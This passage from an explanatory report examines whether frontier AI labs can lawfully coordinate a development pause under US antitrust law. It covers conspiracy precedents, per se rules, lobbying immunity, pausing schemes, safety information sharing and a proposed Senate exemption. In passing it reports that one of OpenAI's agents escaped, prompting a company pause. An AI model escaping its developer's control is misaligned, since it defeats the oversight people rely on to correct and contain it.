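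An agreement does not have to be signed, however. In the 1930s a Texas cinema chain, Interstate Circuit, wrote to eight film distributors demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight, and the distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that the distributors had conspired, because each went along with the plan knowing that it involved the others.

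The subscribers can argue that Amodei's essay was a similar invitation and that the three replies accepted it. But the replies contained no limit, date or penalty, so it is unclear what the companies would have agreed to do. OpenAI's pause later that month is also weak evidence of a deal, because one of its agents had escaped, which gave the company its own reason to pause.

The labs' later talks about common limits are riskier for them because, if they settle on a number, a plaintiff will have little trouble proving that they agreed.

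### Condemned outright, or weighed

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A joint venture might reduce rivalry between two companies but let them make a product that neither could make alone. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

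*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treats the pause as a restriction of output, the labs lose once the plaintiffs prove that the agreement exists.

The labs would have two arguments against this. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to arrangements they have little experience with, and a pause in AI development would be new to them. They also apply it where a product could not exist unless competitors cooperated, as when sports teams must agree on the rules of the game. The second argument is much weaker for AI, because the labs already sell their models without a pact.

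### The engineers who pleaded safety

Being judged under the rule of reason might not help the labs much. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous.

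The labs' argument for pacing closely resembles the one the engineers lost. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't customers. The second difference is smaller than it looks, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who did not hire the engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers' ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, whereas a pause could apply only to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities.

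The ruling still allows safety arguments that are also arguments about competition. If labs agree on a common test and publish the results, customers can compare models more easily, which helps the safer lab win business. An agreement to withhold the models themselves has no such benefit.

### Lobbying is protected

Rivals may act together to ask for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors or customers. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it rejected trucking companies' claim against railroads that had campaigned for laws unfavourable to trucks. The AI employees' July appeal to the US government is therefore fairly safe from antitrust claims, and so is a joint request for an antitrust exemption. The subscribers say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption.

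But the protection covers only the request to the government. Labs can jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but if they agree to observe that limit while Congress considers it, their agreement is subject to Section 1.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how the labs arrange a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, releasing it and publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards. Work resumes once the models meet predefined safety thresholds.

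Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, which Felstead (2025) analyses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| Version | What each lab does | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Signs its own contract with a shared auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed | Considerable, but easier to defend |
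| Pausing agreement | Signs a contract with its rivals to test, notify and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Pausing requirement | Obeys a law | None |

With a mutual auditor, no lab signs anything with a rival, but a court could still find a conspiracy. In the cinema case, the Court found one even though the distributors had made separate deals with the same chain. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs a respectable argument for the rule of reason, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output.

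Felstead's most important point is that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. These features include firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification, and consequences for cheating. In the earlier example of two labs that meet repeatedly, each stays careful because the other would discover and punish its cheating. A judge would see this as competitors policing a limit on output.

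OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it raises the same problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead notes that the resulting deal might be an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output.

### Sharing safety information

Cooperation carries much less antitrust risk when every lab remains free to release what it likes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also has an arrangement for sharing information. Felstead expects that courts would uphold most joint testing, incident reports and exchanges of safety methods.

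A lab that shares an unreleased model with a competitor for testing also reveals how good the model is, and perhaps when it will go on sale. This creates an antitrust risk, because rivals that know each other's release dates and prices can compete less hard without ever agreeing to. Labs also could not agree to keep prices up to pay for safety research, because that would be price fixing. They could not divide customers either, with one lab selling only to businesses and the other only to consumers.

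An embedded evaluator checking a pacing agreement would be passing on commercial secrets if it told every lab how much computing power the others were using. Reporting only whether each lab is below the agreed limit would reveal much less and still expose cheating.

### Asking the agencies first

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. A company can describe a plan to the department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would reassure labs that want to share test results, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

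The two agencies also published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000. These presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members together had at most 20 per cent of the market, and that a joint research project was lawful if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable research. Neither presumption would have helped the frontier labs much, because there are so few of them. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies in May to include guidance on AI safety and security.

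### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the agencies can limit their liability to single instead of triple damages if they later lose a case. In the earlier example, this would reduce the subscribers' damages from $360 million to $120 million. MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, updated its notification in May 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *MLCommons Updates Global Team for Antitrust Collaboration Protection* (2025).

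Labs could use this law to design safety tests together. It does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it would probably not protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

The act also protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part. The exclusion makes sense because companies can use standard-setting to block a rival product. In 1980, when makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve a plastic alternative, they recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Plastic lost by four votes. The steel makers claimed to be worried about fire safety. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust exemption for lobbying did not cover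 them, even though many governments adopt the association's code as law.

### Agreements that the government sponsors

Government approval is no defence unless a statute makes it one. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said officials had known about the scheme, but the Court held that even tacit official approval would not have made them immune. So President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would not by itself protect the companies that signed it if they used the Accord to agree on a slowdown.

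The Defense Production Act gives competitors an antitrust defence when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors, provided the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A slowdown would be an odd use of the act, which exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, and the government would have to support it.

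The cleanest solution to the antitrust problem is for Congress to order the pause, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Regulation would then replace the private pact.

### The Senate's draft exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, tried instead to protect voluntary cooperation. They offered an amendment to the annual defence bill, which appears in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026. The amendment would have protected companies that share information or assistance about serious AI security risks. These include AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, the loss of human control over an AI system, theft by a hostile state, and AI that improves itself in ways that might lead to one of the other dangers.

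The amendment also dealt with slowdowns, two months before Amodei's essay. Companies could exchange information to coordinate delaying or limiting training or release, as long as they first gave the attorney general written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively for safety.

These conditions are less strict than they seem. The attorney general would receive the notice but would not have to approve the plan, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure. The ban on price fixing and market division would apply to sharing information but not to coordinated delays. However, the text would protect exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate a delay, so a plaintiff could argue that the delay itself was still illegal. A lab's lawyers might therefore remain nervous even if the amendment became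 law.

Robert Latta proposed similar wording in the House of Representatives (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), and Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on 23 July. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which foreign labs train their models on the output of American ones. The office said the attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

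*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies were still asking for an exemption in October, by then a broad one that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

### How officials and antitrust experts reacted

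That headline suggests the administration suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Even so, his remark gives no encouragement to a lab that needs a favourable letter from the agencies.

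Some of the administration's opponents are also skeptical of the companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" when she discussed the White House Accord with ABC News. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also suggests a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

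In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether a safety slowdown needed special protection. According to its report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several recommended business review letters. One preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another warned that weighing lost competition against safety might conflict with the engineers' case and would invite companies to use every other social goal as a defense.

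The answers are short and anonymous, so they show what antitrust specialists tend to think but not how a court would rule. If that respondent is right about the engineers' case, guidance could clarify how labs may share information, but only Congress could make a real pause lawful.

### Cartels and chilled cooperation

The two fears in this debate concern agreements that may look alike on paper. The table compares two pacts, and in each, two labs stop racing and agree to release their models later. The first pact uses the earlier figures for labs that move from fast to careful, and adds a loss for customers who have to wait. In the second, the labs use safety as an excuse to keep prices high.

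| Change compared with racing | Labs | Customers | Outsiders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact to finish safety tests | +6 | −4 | +15 | +17 |
| Pact to keep prices high | +6 | −10 | 0 | −4 |

Antitrust law protects the labs' customers. A court that considers only them will condemn both pacts, even though the first greatly benefits society. But if courts accepted any plausible claim that a pact prevents harm to outsiders, the second pair of labs would make that claim too, and it would be difficult to disprove because the harm to outsiders is so uncertain.

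In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced pollution from cars. The companies ran a joint research programme on smog that looked public-spirited, but the department said they had used it to make sure none of them installed better equipment before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI labs could do something similar by agreeing on a safety standard and promising not to exceed it, which would end any competition among them to be safer.

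The opposite fear is that labs will avoid useful cooperation because it might be illegal. In the earlier example, each lab earns 3 more when both are careful than when both are fast. If there is a one in five chance that a court will strike down their agreement and award damages of more than 15 per lab, signing is not worthwhile. Without the agreement, outsiders lose 15 that it would have saved them. In Just Security, supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill argue that uncertainty about the law already deters legitimate collaboration.

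The evidence for this fear comes largely from companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and from their advisers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without one. But the September lawsuit makes the fear more credible, because an essay and a few short replies led to a suit against four companies in less than a week.

Deterring cooperation seems the more serious risk for shared tests and incident reports, where labs give up little competition and a narrow exemption would do customers little harm. For joint limits on training or release, the risk of a cartel is more serious. An exemption for those limits should at least require official approval instead of a confidential notice, leave each lab free to set its own prices and do extra safety work, and expire unless renewed. A public body would need enough expertise to judge whether the danger was real, which is much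 of what a regulator would need.

### OpenAI's view that no waiver is needed

When Amodei asked for a waiver, Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He is right about the steps a lab can take alone. It can admit outside evaluators and pause its own training without anyone's permission. A lab that waited for an exemption before doing any of this would be using antitrust law as an excuse.

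OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is different because it asks every frontier lab to promise not to pass a common limit. If the labs negotiate that limit and make their promises depend on one another's, they will probably have an agreement under Section 1. Each lab could instead announce its own limit and keep to it whatever the others did. This would be much safer legally but would leave a careful lab exposed to competition from a faster rival.
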